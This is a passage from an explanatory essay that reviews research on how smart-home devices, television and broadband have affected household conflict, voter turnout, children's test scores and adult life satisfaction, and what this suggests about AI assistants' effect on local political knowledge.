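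| Someone at home had used one to monitor them | 9% |

More people reported benefits than conflict, but the survey did not measure how serious either was. Some of the benefits are familiar from television, such as couples feeling closer when they watch films together. The respondents were mostly young, with 82 percent under 45, and none came from households that had refused such devices altogether.

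Some conflicts depended on who had set up the device. One woman's husband installed smart bulbs, taped over the light switches and made the family control the lights by voice. She could no longer turn the lights off silently when the children fell asleep, and the voice assistant didn't always recognize the children's speech. They argued, and she gave in. In another home, the thermostat used the wife's phone to detect whether anyone was home, so it could switch to its energy-saving setting when she went out, even if her husband was still there. Families argued over the television too, but anyone in the room could operate it with the dial.

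Disagreements did not always end in the enthusiast's favour. One man bought an Amazon Echo to play music and returned it because his wife was nervous about it listening to them. The most common response among people who reported disagreements was to talk about how to use the device.

Fifteen percent said they had monitored someone, but only 9 percent said someone had monitored them. The gap could mean that some people do not know they have been monitored, or that many of the 15 percent were parents watching children, who did not take the survey. Apthorpe and colleagues did not separate partners from children in these figures, so the figures cannot show how common it is for people to monitor a partner. They also cite reports of domestic abusers using connected devices to control others in their homes. Victims might not feel safe answering a questionnaire honestly, or might not qualify for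 it because the device is not in their own name.

The interviews show more clearly how monitoring comes about. One mother had about six cameras in the main areas of her home, mostly for security. She had not installed them to watch her son, but when he became a teenager he came to see them as an invasion of privacy. In a shared house, a young man had assumed the cameras were only there to deter burglars. When he found out they were recording, he confronted the housemate who had installed them, and the housemate asked him not to tell the others.

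The same function can help one household and trouble another. One man's mother was ill and finding the telephone harder to use, so he installed an Echo in her house and could speak to her without her having to answer. A teenager might reasonably object if a parent could do the same in their bedroom. The device does the same thing in both homes, so this is a good case for domestication, provided that the person being called has some say.

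Guests usually have no say in decisions about a household's devices. When one interviewee's brothers held a party, the doorbell filmed her boyfriend carrying about ten pizzas into the house, and her parents received the picture. This was fairly harmless, but he had taken no part in any decision about the doorbell. Domestication theory describes household members agreeing on rules among themselves, which does little for a visitor, a cleaner or a child's friend. Apthorpe and colleagues surveyed residents, so their figures do not show how often guests object to devices or even notice them.

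### Where television stops being a guide

A television set of the 1950s did not report on the people watching it, so a family could hide it behind false books without affecting anyone's privacy. A hidden camera or microphone is more worrying than a visible one. Hong (2021), in *Technofutures in Stasis*, describes how the technologist Mark Weiser promoted a future, in the 1990s, in which computers would "disappear into the woodwork". Hidden computers are convenient for the person who installed them and knows where they are. Hong argues that such visions also carried old assumptions about family and housework into new products, and left out questions of power. Apthorpe and colleagues similarly criticise manufacturers, who seem to design for a couple with or without young children. Those designs suit teenagers, housemates and older people with carers poorly.

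Television's history can suggest what households may argue about, such as which room a device goes in, children's bedtimes and who gets to decide. It cannot show how people behave when a partner can check a recording later, which is a separate problem from what the manufacturer collects. For understanding that behavior, a survey of camera owners is more useful than any study of television, though the one by Apthorpe and colleagues came out before conversational assistants spread to home speakers.

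Those assistants can also skip the first stage of domestication, since they can arrive as a software update. In 2019 parents might have agreed to let a child have a music speaker in the bedroom. Once the speaker can hold a long conversation, that rule may no longer make sense. The parents can make a new one, but they may be too busy to notice that they need it, especially if only the child uses the speaker.

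Robots will probably make rules about rooms harder to keep. The young man in the shared house persuaded his housemate not to put a camera by the downstairs entrance because people might walk past it half dressed. That agreement worked because a fixed camera stays where people put it. If a robot carried a camera around the house, the housemates would have to agree on where it could go and when, and whoever controlled the app might be able to change those limits without telling anyone.

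## Political participation: the device or what it carries

Families could decide where to put a television and when to switch it off, but not what the local station broadcast. American turnout fell after television arrived, and either the device or its programmes could explain why. Any device that fills the evening with easy entertainment may draw people away from public life. Or early American programmes may have told people too little about the candidates, in which case better ones would have done no harm. If the device was to blame, home internet and AI assistants should lower turnout too, but if the programmes were, the effect of a newer device depends on what people learn from it.

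### Television and American turnout

Gentzkow measured turnout as the number of votes for Congress in a county, divided by the number of people legally entitled to vote there. The data cover 3,081 counties from 1940 to about 1970. Families bought sets over several years and political knowledge takes time to fade, so Gentzkow estimated how much turnout changed with each additional year of television:

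| Change in turnout per year of television, in percentage points | Basic comparison | Full controls |
|---|---|---|
| All elections | −0.42 | −0.14 |
| Off-year elections | −0.49 | −0.20 |
| Presidential years | −0.33 | −0.07 |

Off-year elections are the congressional elections held between presidential ones, when every race is for a state, district or local office. The basic comparison accounts for permanent differences between counties and for changes that affected a whole region. The full controls also account for turnout changing differently over time in counties with different populations, incomes and 1940 turnout, because big, rich cities got television first and their turnout may have been changing for other reasons.

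With full controls, television lowered off-year turnout by about two percentage points per decade. The estimated effect on presidential turnout is smaller, and its margin of error runs from a fall of 1.5 points per decade to a very slight rise, so it could well be zero.

The controls shrink the overall estimate by two-thirds, so differences that Gentzkow didn't measure might explain some of the rest. But further controls for race, density and urban population hardly changed the result. Gentzkow also sorted counties into thirds by each of six characteristics and repeated the basic comparison within each third. Turnout fell with television in all 18 groups, and clearly in 17. It fell more in the least densely populated counties than in the densest, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a big-city trend were responsible. The timing also fits an effect of television. After adjustment,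 turnout in counties that got television between 1945 and 1951 fell until about 1950 relative to counties that got it later, and the gap more or less stopped growing once the later counties had television too.

Television's share of the long decline in American turnout is much less certain. Outside the South, average off-year turnout was 11 points lower in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 1950s, and presidential-year turnout was 13 points lower. (In the South, black voters' return to the polls hid part of the decline.) In Gentzkow's preferred model, television accounts for 5.6 points of the off-year decline, or about half, and 3.1 points of the presidential-year decline, or about a quarter. Other reasonable versions of the model put the off-year effect between 4.1 and 9.5 points, or 37 to 86 percent of the decline. The data cannot show how long the effect lasted, which ranges from under six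 years in one version to 93 in another. Gentzkow advises "a great deal of caution" about these totals, and the estimate that television caused half of the off-year decline is best read as a central guess.

### The news that television replaced

The 1952 election survey suggested that people with television read and heard less about the campaign from other sources. The average household's radio listening fell from four hours a day in 1950 to just over two in 1955, and ratings for evening radio programmes in New York fell by 60 to 80 percent between 1948 and 1951. Newspaper circulation also fell in states that got television early, relative to states that got it late.

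Many people in counties with a station followed the 1952 campaign on television, but coverage was thin. The text of a national newscast in the 1950s would have filled three columns on the front page of the *New York Times*, and most of it concerned national affairs. In polls between 1952 and 1972, about twice as many people said they learned about national elections mainly from television as from newspapers, but more named newspapers as their main source on local elections.

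If lost information kept people from voting, the loss should have been greatest for the most local races. After the 1952 election, interviewers asked people who had voted in each race to name the candidate they chose. Voters in counties with television were 34 percentage points less likely to name their candidate for the House of Representatives, 24 points for the Senate and 11 points for governor, though the last gap could be due to chance. This order fits the explanation, since House districts are usually much smaller than states.

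Gentzkow also tested the idea by comparing markets with different numbers of congressional districts, since a station that covers ten districts can give each race less airtime than one that covers two. Television lowered off-year turnout more in markets with many districts, by about 18 percent for every six or so additional districts, and the number of districts made no clear difference in presidential years. These results support the explanation, but it also implies that people in markets with many districts should have known less about their House candidates, and the survey showed no sign of that.

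People who kept buying a newspaper may have lost local news too. In a model by Angelucci and colleagues, national television news can lead newspapers to provide less local news. If that happened, counting only the people who stopped reading would understate the loss of local news.

### Norway, where turnout rose

Norwegian television began as a state service and reached municipalities at different times in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly because of geography. Sorensen (2016), in *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, compared turnout across municipalities over four decades and followed individuals through three successive election studies. Television immediately became a major source of political information. People became more interested in politics, and turnout rose by a modest but statistically significant amount.

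This is hard to reconcile with the idea that television sets keep people from voting regardless of what they show. But Norway differed from the United States in many ways besides its programmes, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

Norway's later experience with cable television is more informative. After the government liberalised broadcasting in 1981, cable companies brought commercial channels to some places before others. Ellingsen and Hernæs (2018), in *The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy*, found that turnout in municipal elections fell where more homes had cable, and that people there came across less political information in the media. Norwegian turnout had risen when state television arrived, so an explanation that blames the device would have to account for opposite responses twenty years apart. The cable result, however, covers only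 municipal elections and measures the effect of gaining more channels rather than getting a first television.

### Canada's two kinds of station

Canada comes closest to an experiment that isolates the effect of programmes from that of the device. Its first stations opened in Montreal and Toronto in September 1952, and within two years three-quarters of the population could receive television. The government wanted to cover a huge country quickly and feared that Canadians would come to depend on American programmes, so until 1958 it allowed only one station in any area. Some areas got a station run by the public broadcaster, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), and others got a private one. Viewers who relied on Canadian stations could not choose between the two kinds.

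Both public and private stations carried the CBC's national programmes. Private stations added American entertainment, which was popular but cost money to import, and local news, which was cheap to make. *From Couch to Poll* (Bühler and Dickens, 2024) used programme records to measure the difference. For every hour of nationally produced information in prime time, private stations broadcast 40 minutes of locally produced information and public stations broadcast 18. During the day, 96.5 percent of the information on private stations was produced locally, compared with 5.1 percent on public ones. These figures classify programmes by where they were made, not by subject, so some of the local minutes presumably went to weather or farm prices.

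Television reached Toronto and Montreal first, and districts near them got a signal earlier than remote ones. Because this order was not random, Bühler and Dickens simulated 500 alternative histories in which transmitters went on air in a somewhat different order. In the simulations, Toronto's transmitter had the best chance of opening early, while the one in Timmins, a small city 700 kilometres to the north, had a lower chance. Averaging the simulations gives the signal each district could have expected in each election year. They then checked whether turnout changed more in districts whose actual signal was stronger than expected. Those districts were lucky, much like American cities whose licences came through just before the freeze.

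In the final results, published in 2026, public television reduced turnout by 2.1 percentage points relative to districts without television, according to *National Content, Local Consequences*, a research network's summary of the article (190researchblog). In districts with private stations, turnout was indistinguishable from its level before television. Brock University's *Economics Professor Andrew Dickens Examines How Local TV News Shapes Political Engagement* (2026) attributes the difference to locally relevant information. A two-point effect is not trivial, since between 8 and 12 percent of district races in those years had a margin of two to three points or less.

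The working paper also considers other explanations. Entertainment is unlikely to have kept people from voting, because turnout fell less around private stations, which broadcast slightly more of it. Giving up newspapers is also an unlikely cause, because newspaper circulation fell at similar rates in cities with public and private stations, but turnout differed between the two kinds of district. Neither kind of station shifted votes between the parties, which biased news might have done.

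The main weakness is that the government chose which areas got a public station rather than assigning them at random. It put public stations in the two biggest cities before it licensed any private ones. The simulations address when a signal arrived, but not who owned the station. If something else was depressing turnout in big cities during the 1950s, it could look like an effect of public television. Bühler and Dickens find that turnout had followed similar trends in both kinds of district before television, and they adjust for earlier differences in density, earnings, age, literacy and urbanisation, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

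### What members of parliament did

Politicians have less reason to talk about their districts if voters there will not hear about it. Bühler and Dickens used an algorithm to search members' speeches in Canada's House of Commons for the names of towns and other populated places, and checked whether each place was in the member's own district. They also counted how often members voted against their party's majority.

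In the published results, members from districts with public television made their speeches less local by about 0.29 standard deviations. That would move a typical member from the middle of the House to about 39th out of 100, ranked from least to most local. They also voted with their party more often than members from districts with private stations. The incumbency advantage rose by roughly 11 percent in districts with public television, perhaps because voters knew too little about challengers, and did not rise in the others.

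These results are less settled than the one on turnout, because the 2024 version of the study reached different conclusions. In that version, members from public-television districts spoke about their districts as much as members from districts without television did, and members from private-television districts spoke about theirs more than those from public-television districts. Television also gave sitting members no clear advantage, either for themselves or for their parties. In both versions, members from private-television districts were more locally minded than those from public-television districts, but the versions differ on whether public television reduced members' local focus or private television increased it.

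### One explanation for three countries

The explanation that best fits all this is that people are more likely to vote when they know something about their choices. A new medium's effect on that knowledge is the information it adds minus the information it displaces.

A hypothetical voter gets 30 minutes of local political news a week from a newspaper and the radio. She buys a television, and her newspaper and radio news falls to 18 minutes. If the television station gives her 12 minutes of local politics a week, her total is still 30. If it gives her three, her total drops to 21. Her cousin on a remote farm got only five minutes before he had a television and still gets them, so even three minutes from the station leaves him better informed.

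| New service | Political information | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| United States, first stations | Brief and mainly national news, replacing newspapers and radio | Fell, mainly in off-year elections |
| Norway, state television | A major new source | Rose modestly |
| Norway, commercial cable | People came across less of it | Fell in municipal elections |
| Canada, public stations | National news with little local news, as newspaper circulation fell | Fell |
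| Canada, private stations | National and local news, as newspaper circulation fell | No clear change |

Station ownership does not predict television's effect on turnout. Commercial stations lowered turnout in the United States, where they offered little local politics, but private stations in Canada offered more local politics and did not lower turnout.

The explanation fits public television less well, because public television raised turnout in Norway and lowered it in Canada. The voting systems may be part of the reason. Canadians elect one member for each district even in a national election, so they need to know about local candidates. Norwegians vote for party lists, and national news about the parties may tell them most of what they need. Norwegians may also have had less political news to lose when television arrived, or may have kept reading their newspapers. Norwegian television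 started about ten years later, when broadcasters had more experience with news, whereas the CBC introduced its daily newscast only in 1953.

Any of these explanations could be right, but all of them were proposed after the results were known. With three countries and several adjustable explanations, almost any pattern could be made to fit. The voting-system explanation can at least be tested. If it is right, national public television should have lowered turnout in other countries with single-member districts but not in countries with party lists. For now, there is considerably stronger evidence that programmes matter than there is about which ones do.

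The local content of television can also change long after people buy their sets. In the Niskanen Center's *Can TV News Keep Politics Local?* (2021), Moskowitz reports that local television news in the United States helps people learn about their governors and senators and encourages them to split their votes between parties. McCrain reports that local stations covered more national politics after the Sinclair broadcasting group bought them. Neither finding concerns turnout, but viewers of the Sinclair stations got a different kind of news on the same sets and channels.

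### Broadband and voting

Home internet provides a test on a different device. Early broadband in Germany ran over copper telephone wires and generally did not work in homes connected to the local exchange by more than about 4,200 metres of wire. Engineers had chosen most West German exchange sites in the 1960s, when this distance made no difference to a phone call. As a result, one village could get broadband while a neighbouring village on the same exchange could not.

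Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014), in *E-lections*, compared 3,333 such municipalities in West Germany. In those beyond the limit, the share of households that could get broadband was about 14 percentage points lower. From this difference, they estimated that going from no broadband to full availability lowered turnout by about 3.6 percentage points. A separate comparison, using places that happened to lie near a second exchange, gave an estimate of 3.4 points with a wider margin of error. Turnout trends in the villages had shown no such difference during the 1990s, before broadband existed.

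A simple comparison of places with more and less broadband would have missed nearly all of this effect, because it shows a difference of only 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The likely reason is that companies preferred to build where people were richer and better educated, and such people vote more.

Turnout in the 3,333 municipalities fell by 7.5 points between the late 1990s and 2004–2008, while broadband availability rose from zero to 77 percent. Multiplying 0.77 by 3.6 gives 2.8 points, so broadband would account for a little more than a third of the fall.

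In both Germany and the United States, people voted less in the elections covered by the media they had turned away from. In Germany, broadband took time from television, the main source of information about politics beyond the local level, while newspaper circulation held up. Turnout fell mainly in state and federal elections, with only a small and uncertain effect in local ones. In the United States, people had given up newspapers and radio for television, and turnout fell mainly in the more local elections. We would expect this pattern if the loss of information matters, but it would be an odd coincidence if people voted less only because they were spending more time on entertainment.

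There are reasons to be cautious about this. In the 2012 working version, Falck, Gold and Heblich attributed the same pattern to people giving up national newspapers, not television. Broadband also increased the time people spent on entertainment, which could have distracted some of them from voting regardless of what they knew. The study found no effect in East Germany, but its estimate there is so imprecise that broadband could have lowered turnout by seven points or raised it by nearly nine.

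Bühler and Dickens list a study of British local elections by Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019) among those in which the internet lowered political participation, but in Germany broadband hardly affected local elections. The two findings are compatible if British internet users gave up sources that covered local politics, so a forecaster would need to know what people in each country read and watched before they had the internet.

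### Why the Italian effect reversed

Italy had a similar telephone network and, at first, a similar result. In *Politics 2.0*, Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018) used data from 1996 to 2013 and the fact that broadband cost more to provide in some municipalities because of their position in the old network. Broadband substantially lowered turnout in parliamentary elections up to 2008.

Broadband's negative effect on voting later reversed. According to *Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio, 2013), the earlier version of the paper, the people who had stopped voting were mainly at the ideological extremes. Broadband was meanwhile encouraging other political activity, both online and offline. New political leaders eventually used the internet to reach people who had dropped out, and the negative effect disappeared.

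In *Internet and Voting in the Web 2.0 Era*, Poy and Schueller (2016) also found a positive effect when they compared places before and after a local Italian policy to extend broadband. The policy raised both household subscriptions and turnout in national parliamentary elections. Party vote shares also shifted, though Poy and Schueller think those shifts were probably temporary.

In 2008, what Italians could find through their home internet connection changed, and so did who was trying to reach them, but the device itself stayed the same. This is further evidence against blaming the device, but it also complicates the idea that turnout follows the amount of news. The Italians who stopped voting held strong views, so ignorance of politics was probably not their main problem. They may have lacked a party they thought worth voting for, and the internet later helped people organise one.

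The German data end in 2008, before social media played much of a role in German campaigns. The Italian case suggests that anyone using those data to forecast that broadband will lower turnout should limit the forecast to a set period, because politicians take time to learn how to use a new medium and may then undo its first effects.

### Assistants that answer political questions

These studies suggest that AI assistants will lower turnout where they replace a source that covered the races on people's ballots and have little information about those races themselves. They will probably raise turnout where people had no such source and now get useful answers. The effect should be larger in council and district elections than in presidential ones, because people hear about presidential elections from many other sources.

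A television station that covered ten districts had to divide its half-hour of news between them, but an AI assistant can answer a question about any district without taking time from another. However, if no reporter went to the council meeting and the council published nothing, the assistant has no reliable way to find out how a member voted. It can spread local reporting much more widely than a newspaper could, but it cannot replace the reporter. If people stop paying for the newspaper because the assistant summarises it, the answers may get worse a few years later.

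Television also brought news to people who had not asked for it. Someone waiting for a comedy might sit through the bulletin before it. An assistant mostly answers what people ask, and people who don't know about a council election are unlikely to ask who is standing.

A hypothetical town illustrates how much this could matter. Of its 1,000 eligible voters, 300 follow the council race in a local newspaper and 700 know nothing about it. Then 100 of the readers replace the newspaper with an AI assistant, and 40 of them ask it about the race. Suppose knowing about the candidates makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to vote.

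| | People who know about the race | Change in turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 300 | |
| Assistant has no local information | 200 | −2.0 points |
| It has local information, and 35 of the 700 ask | 275 | −0.5 points |
| It has local information, and 140 of the 700 ask | 380 | +1.6 points |

Turnout still falls slightly if the assistant provides good information but users aren't curious about politics. It rises only if a fair number of people who never followed local politics start asking about it. An assistant that mentioned upcoming elections unprompted could affect turnout more than one with somewhat better answers, but this would also give its manufacturer a good deal of influence over which elections people hear about.

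All this assumes the AI's answers are right. A wrong polling date could cause someone to miss the vote, and a confident mistake about a candidate could be worse than no answer. Newspapers make mistakes too, but many people read the same paper, so somebody is likely to notice and complain. An AI's mistake in a private conversation is less likely to be caught, because it may reach only one person, who has no reason to doubt it.

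Some early evidence about what assistants replace comes from Blank and colleagues, who found that news sites' share of browsing fell in households that used ChatGPT. This fits the worry that assistants displace news, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because those households also browsed much more in total. If a household's browsing triples and the share going to news halves, it spends 50 percent more time on news than before. A national headline and a report on the school board also both count as news, although the television studies suggest that they affect voting quite differently.

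Assistants might also affect politicians, as television seems to have done in Canada. A voter can ask an assistant how her representative voted last month and whether he has ever mentioned her town. If enough voters did so, members might speak about their districts more, even if turnout stayed the same. They might also fill their speeches with place names for assistants to find, and say little else. Counting place names, as Bühler and Dickens did, would then no longer be a good way to measure whether members serve their districts.

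A direct test would copy the Canadian comparison. Suppose a company can add checked information about local candidates to its assistant in only half of a state's counties before the next election. If it chose those counties at random, researchers could compare turnout in the two halves. Everyone would have the same device and national news, and only the local information would differ. The researchers would also need to ask people what they had stopped reading, because the assistant could raise turnout in a county without a newspaper and lower it in one that still has a good one.

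## Children's learning and people's well-being

Children who watch a lot of television tend to do worse at school, and adults who watch a lot tend to be less satisfied with their lives. Self-selection could produce both patterns, though many people have concluded from them that television harms learning and well-being. Studies that account for self-selection have found that television raised test scores in some places and lowered them in others.

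Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Does Television Rot Your Brain?*, show how easily comparing heavy and light viewers can mislead. They used a 1965 survey of American pupils. When they adjusted for family background, such as race and parents' education, but not for wealth, pupils who watched more television had higher test scores. When they adjusted for wealth but not for family background, pupils who watched more had lower scores.

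Among the same pupils taking the same tests, children of better-educated parents watched less television and scored higher, so leaving out parents' education makes television look harmful. Leaving out wealth makes it look beneficial, because children from homes with more possessions watched more and also scored higher. A researcher therefore can't be sure whether any remaining error makes television look better or worse than it is.

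That may be why experts disagreed for so long. *Key Beliefs About TV's Ill Effects Remain Unproven, Study Finds* (Walsh, 1988) reported on a review by the psychologists Anderson and Collins, who concluded that many common beliefs about television's harm to reading, homework and attention were wrong or unsupported. They did not conclude that television was harmless, because nobody had done the research on some important questions.

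### A Canadian town before and after television

A Canadian town in a steep valley could not receive a television signal until 1973. The psychologist Williams called it Notel and compared it with two similar towns nearby that already had television. Researchers tested people in all three towns before Notel got television and again about two years later.

Harrison's *The relationship between television viewing and school children's performance* describes part of this work. Fourth- and seventh-grade children had to think of as many uses as they could for everyday objects and say what abstract patterns might be. They also took vocabulary and block-design tests from a standard intelligence scale. Harrison's *The relationship of television viewing to creativity and intelligence* reports on 160 children from the three towns.

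*Does Watching TV Make Us Happy?* (Frey, Benesch and Stutzer, 2005) reports Williams's finding that television reduced children's reading ability and creative thinking, made them more aggressive and strengthened their stereotypes about men and women. Williams also found that adults became worse at solving problems and that people spent less time on sport and at clubs. *Does television impair intellect?* (2007), a summary of a later research review, specifies that reading scores fell among second-graders.

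Notel's residents had not chosen to go without television, so this is much better evidence than a survey of heavy viewers. But only one town got television between the two rounds of tests, so another change there, such as the loss of a good teacher, could distort the result. The groups were also small, with about 27 children each if the 160 were spread evenly over three towns and two grades.

### American preschoolers in the 1950s

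Gentzkow and Shapiro could compare many more places, because the licence freeze meant that television reached American cities in different years. They used the 1965 test scores of more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12 (aged about 11, 14 and 17).

Suppose one city got television in 1948 and another in 1951. In the first city, pupils in all three grades had lived with it since early childhood. In the second, the oldest pupils were already three when it arrived. If early television harms learning, the oldest pupils in the second city should do unusually well compared with younger pupils there, and the first city should show no such pattern.

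The survey did not ask when each family had bought its set, so Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated each pupil's years of preschool television from the share of homes in the pupil's county that had one. If that share was 10 percent when a child was two and rose by one point a year to 14 percent at age six, they counted 0.10 + 0.11 + 0.12 + 0.13 + 0.14 = 0.6 years.

These are their estimates of what one more preschool year with television did to later scores, in standard deviations (SD):

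| Pupils and test | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| All pupils, average of tests | +0.02 |
| All pupils, reading | +0.06 |
| Older two grades, general knowledge | +0.07 |
| Mother did not finish high school, average | +0.04 |
| Mother finished high school, average | +0.01 |
| Non-white pupils, average | +0.05 |
| White pupils, average | Less than +0.01 |
| Never read to before school, average | +0.09 |
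| Regularly read to before school, average | −0.02 |

An effect of 0.02 SD would move a typical child from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and it could easily be due to chance. The gains in reading and general knowledge are somewhat better supported. Children from homes where English was not the main language gained more in reading, which makes sense if they heard much of their English on television.

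The last two rows are the most informative. A child whose parents never read aloud probably gave up something less educational to watch television, while a child who was regularly read to may have missed some stories. The difference between these two groups is statistically significant, but the difference between children whose mothers had a high-school education and those whose mothers did not is not significant. Pupils and parents often disagreed about how much the parents had read aloud, so Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted it from family background. The comparison may therefore pick up other differences between the families.

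This study doesn't show that television is harmless to children, though it is sometimes taken to. Nearly all the pupils could receive television by the age of six, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of watching it at school age. For the preschool years, Gentzkow and Shapiro can rule out only losses above about 0.034 SD per year, and losses within that limit could add up to 0.17 SD over five years.

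### What children gave up

Smaller studies from the time recorded what children did less of to make time for television. In 1959 researchers compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-graders in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. Compared with first-graders in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes on radio, 33 fewer on play, 20 fewer on reading and films, and 13 fewer asleep. These differences total 101 minutes, almost exactly the time they spent watching. Sixth-graders also did 15 minutes less homework.

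Most of the time children spent watching television had previously gone to radio and play, which may be why the average effect on test scores was small. Losing a quarter of an hour of homework seems more likely to affect scores, and the older children were the ones who lost it.

The psychologist Maccoby surveyed 622 children in Boston in 1950 and 1951 and matched those with television to similar children without it. Those with television went to bed almost half an hour later and spent over an hour less in active play. They also spent about an hour and a half more on all media combined, so television did more than replace radio and cinema.

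### More cartoons in Italy

Caria, Checchi and colleagues (2026), in *More Channels, Lower Scores*, studied a more recent change, Italy's switch to digital television. Until 2007, most Italian viewers relied on seven national channels, which showed children's programmes for a few hours in the afternoon. Between 2008 and 2012, the government switched off the analogue signal in 16 areas, one after another. To keep watching, households needed a digital decoder, which gave them more than a hundred new channels, about a dozen of them for children.

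Television channels together showed 12 hours of cartoons and other children's entertainment on an average day in 2007 and 179 hours in 2013. Children's viewing of the two main new children's channels rose from about 5 minutes a day to nearly 30. An educational channel was also available, but hardly any children watched it.

Caria and colleagues compared national test scores from 2010 to 2013 in areas that had switched with those in areas that had not yet done so. In the first spring after the switch, when most pupils had had the new channels for about five months, scores had fallen only slightly. A year later they were 0.08 SD lower in literacy and 0.12 SD lower in mathematics:

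| Change after two years, in SD | Literacy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All pupils | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Primary school | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Middle school | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Primary, mornings only | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Primary, full day | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| Primary, Italian background | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Primary, migrant background | −0.07 | −0.18 |

The share of households with a decoder rose by only about 40 percentage points, from 40 to 80 percent, because many had bought one earlier. If the whole decline came from children in newly equipped homes, their scores fell by 0.08 ÷ 0.4 = 0.20 SD in literacy and 0.12 ÷ 0.4 = 0.30 SD in mathematics. A fall of 0.30 SD would move a typical child from 50th to about 62nd in a group of 100, where 1st is the best.

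Although millions of pupils took the tests, there were only 16 areas, so chance differences in a few of them could produce a false result. Caria and colleagues therefore reassigned the switch-off dates among the areas at random 200 times. Only about 1 percent of these reassignments gave an effect as large as the one found with the real dates. Scores in early and late areas had also been moving together before the switch. The evidence for an overall decline is therefore fairly convincing.

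The differences between groups are less certain, and none is statistically significant. In literacy, full-day pupils were hardly affected, which suggests that other children lost ground because they watched television in their free afternoons. But full-day pupils lost just as much as the others in mathematics, which does not fit that explanation. Children of university graduates also did no better than others, although one might expect them to have given up more educational activities.

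### Why the results differ

In Britain the same technical change had the opposite result. Nieto Castro (2025), in *Television and Academic Achievement*, used the change's staggered timing to compare test scores across more than 32,000 small areas and found that scores rose, mainly among disadvantaged pupils. Lund University's *Can technological innovations in entertainment boost academic performance?* describes how households went from five channels to as many as forty.

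Nieto Castro's explanation is that disadvantaged children spent less time in company where they might drink or get into other trouble. An evening of television may teach a child very little, but it can still be better than an evening drinking in the park with older teenagers. In an earlier version of the paper, Nieto Castro found no change in homework time, so television did not seem to displace study in this case.

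This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The pupils took the tests at about 11, an age when few children drink. Nieto Castro found in the study of employment that the switch also led some British mothers to take part-time jobs. The extra income could have helped their children at school.

The American, Italian and British results can all be right if whether television helps or harms a child depends on what the child watches and what the child would otherwise be doing. A four-year-old in 1955 who heard little English at home might have heard more of it from television, while an Italian seven-year-old with a free afternoon might have watched a cartoon instead of reading a book. The Italian pupils of migrant background lost less in literacy than others did, perhaps because television helped them with the language, though the difference could be due to chance.

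Age probably matters too. The review summarised in *Does television impair intellect?* concluded that entertainment programmes displace reading while children are still learning to decode words and find reading hard. Once they read easily, television seems to make little difference. That would explain why second-graders in Notel were affected, and why Italian primary pupils seem to have lost more than older ones. Preschoolers in the 1950s could not yet read, so television could not displace their reading.

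There is good evidence that educational programmes help children learn. Schwartz (2022), in *Can a TV Show Really Help Kids Develop Reading Skills?*, describes decades of research showing that programmes such as *Sesame Street* taught children letters and numbers, and a newer study in which television taught more complex reading skills. Caria and colleagues also cite research showing that *Sesame Street* improved later school performance, especially among disadvantaged children.

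Entertainment television can harm children's learning, but whether it does seems to depend on the child's age and the alternatives. Much of what children watched in the 1950s was entertainment for adults, and in several surveys their favourite programme was the comedy *I Love Lucy*. This evidently did preschoolers no great harm, and an adult comedy may contain more new words than a cartoon. But *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) found that Italians who had grown up with an all-entertainment network were less cognitively sophisticated as adults.

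### Television and adults' happiness

Frey and colleagues found that heavy television viewers reported lower satisfaction with their lives. They think viewers are tempted to watch more than they consider good for them because the entertainment is immediate and takes only the push of a button, while the harms, such as tiredness or neglected friends, come later.

They also admit that unhappy people may watch more television, and that statistical controls cannot settle which causes which. They therefore checked whether the association was stronger among people with more to lose from wasted time, such as those who can choose their working hours. It was, and they found no negative association among people with little to lose, such as the retired. This fits their account, but something else could cause both the viewing and the unhappiness. For example, a self-employed plumber whose business is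 failing has more time for television and a good reason to be unhappy.

*Television, health, and happiness* (Chadi and Hoffmann, 2026) uses a natural experiment in West Germany. The country had only public channels until 1984, and cable then spread slowly. Ordinary aerials could receive commercial channels only where an existing public transmitter had a powerful frequency to spare. The most powerful of these frequencies went into use in 1988 and covered part of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. People there could now watch *Knight Rider*, an American series about a crime fighter and his talking car, while people further east could not.

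Chadi and Hoffmann used an annual survey of the same people. Those who could receive the new channel watched about 1.6 hours more a week, on top of an average of about 20, and did less housework. Their life satisfaction rose by 0.29 points on a 0-to-10 scale, relative to people elsewhere. Their satisfaction with their health did not fall, and they did not go to the doctor more often. The gain in life satisfaction was weaker in 1991 but still there in 1992.

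In the same survey, people who watched more television were less satisfied with their lives, as Frey and colleagues had found. That association disappeared when Chadi and Hoffmann followed the same people from year to year. The most likely explanation for it is self-selection.

The gain seems suspiciously large. Becoming unemployed lowers life satisfaction by between half a point and one point on the same scale, so 1.6 extra hours of television a week would make up for a third or more of the effect of losing a job. One possible reason is that better programmes made people's usual 20 hours more enjoyable. If so, Chadi and Hoffmann's figure of 0.18 points per extra hour would exaggerate the benefit of watching more, because it divides the whole gain by the 1.6 extra hours. The main result also depends on one region, where other good news in 1989 could have contributed to the gain.

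Even so, the study is strong evidence that moderate television does not make adults miserable. It does not cover children or very heavy viewing over a lifetime. In a 2025 survey by Chadi and Hoffmann, a considerable number of people who had been exposed to commercial television decades earlier said they would change how they had spent their time. Almost all of them meant the time spent watching television, though most respondents had no such regrets.

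### Home computers and loneliness

Home computers offer a check on these lessons, because governments and researchers have sometimes given them to families that could not afford them. Romania gave low-income families a €200 voucher towards a computer if their income fell below a cut-off. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2011) compared children in families just below and just above the cut-off, who were otherwise very similar.

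Children whose families got a voucher had lower school grades but better computer skills, and there was some evidence that they did better on a test of abstract reasoning. Grades seemed to drop less where parents had rules about homework and computer use, though parents who set rules may differ in other ways. The overall result looks much like the television evidence, because using the computer took time from schoolwork but children also learned something from it that school grades did not measure.

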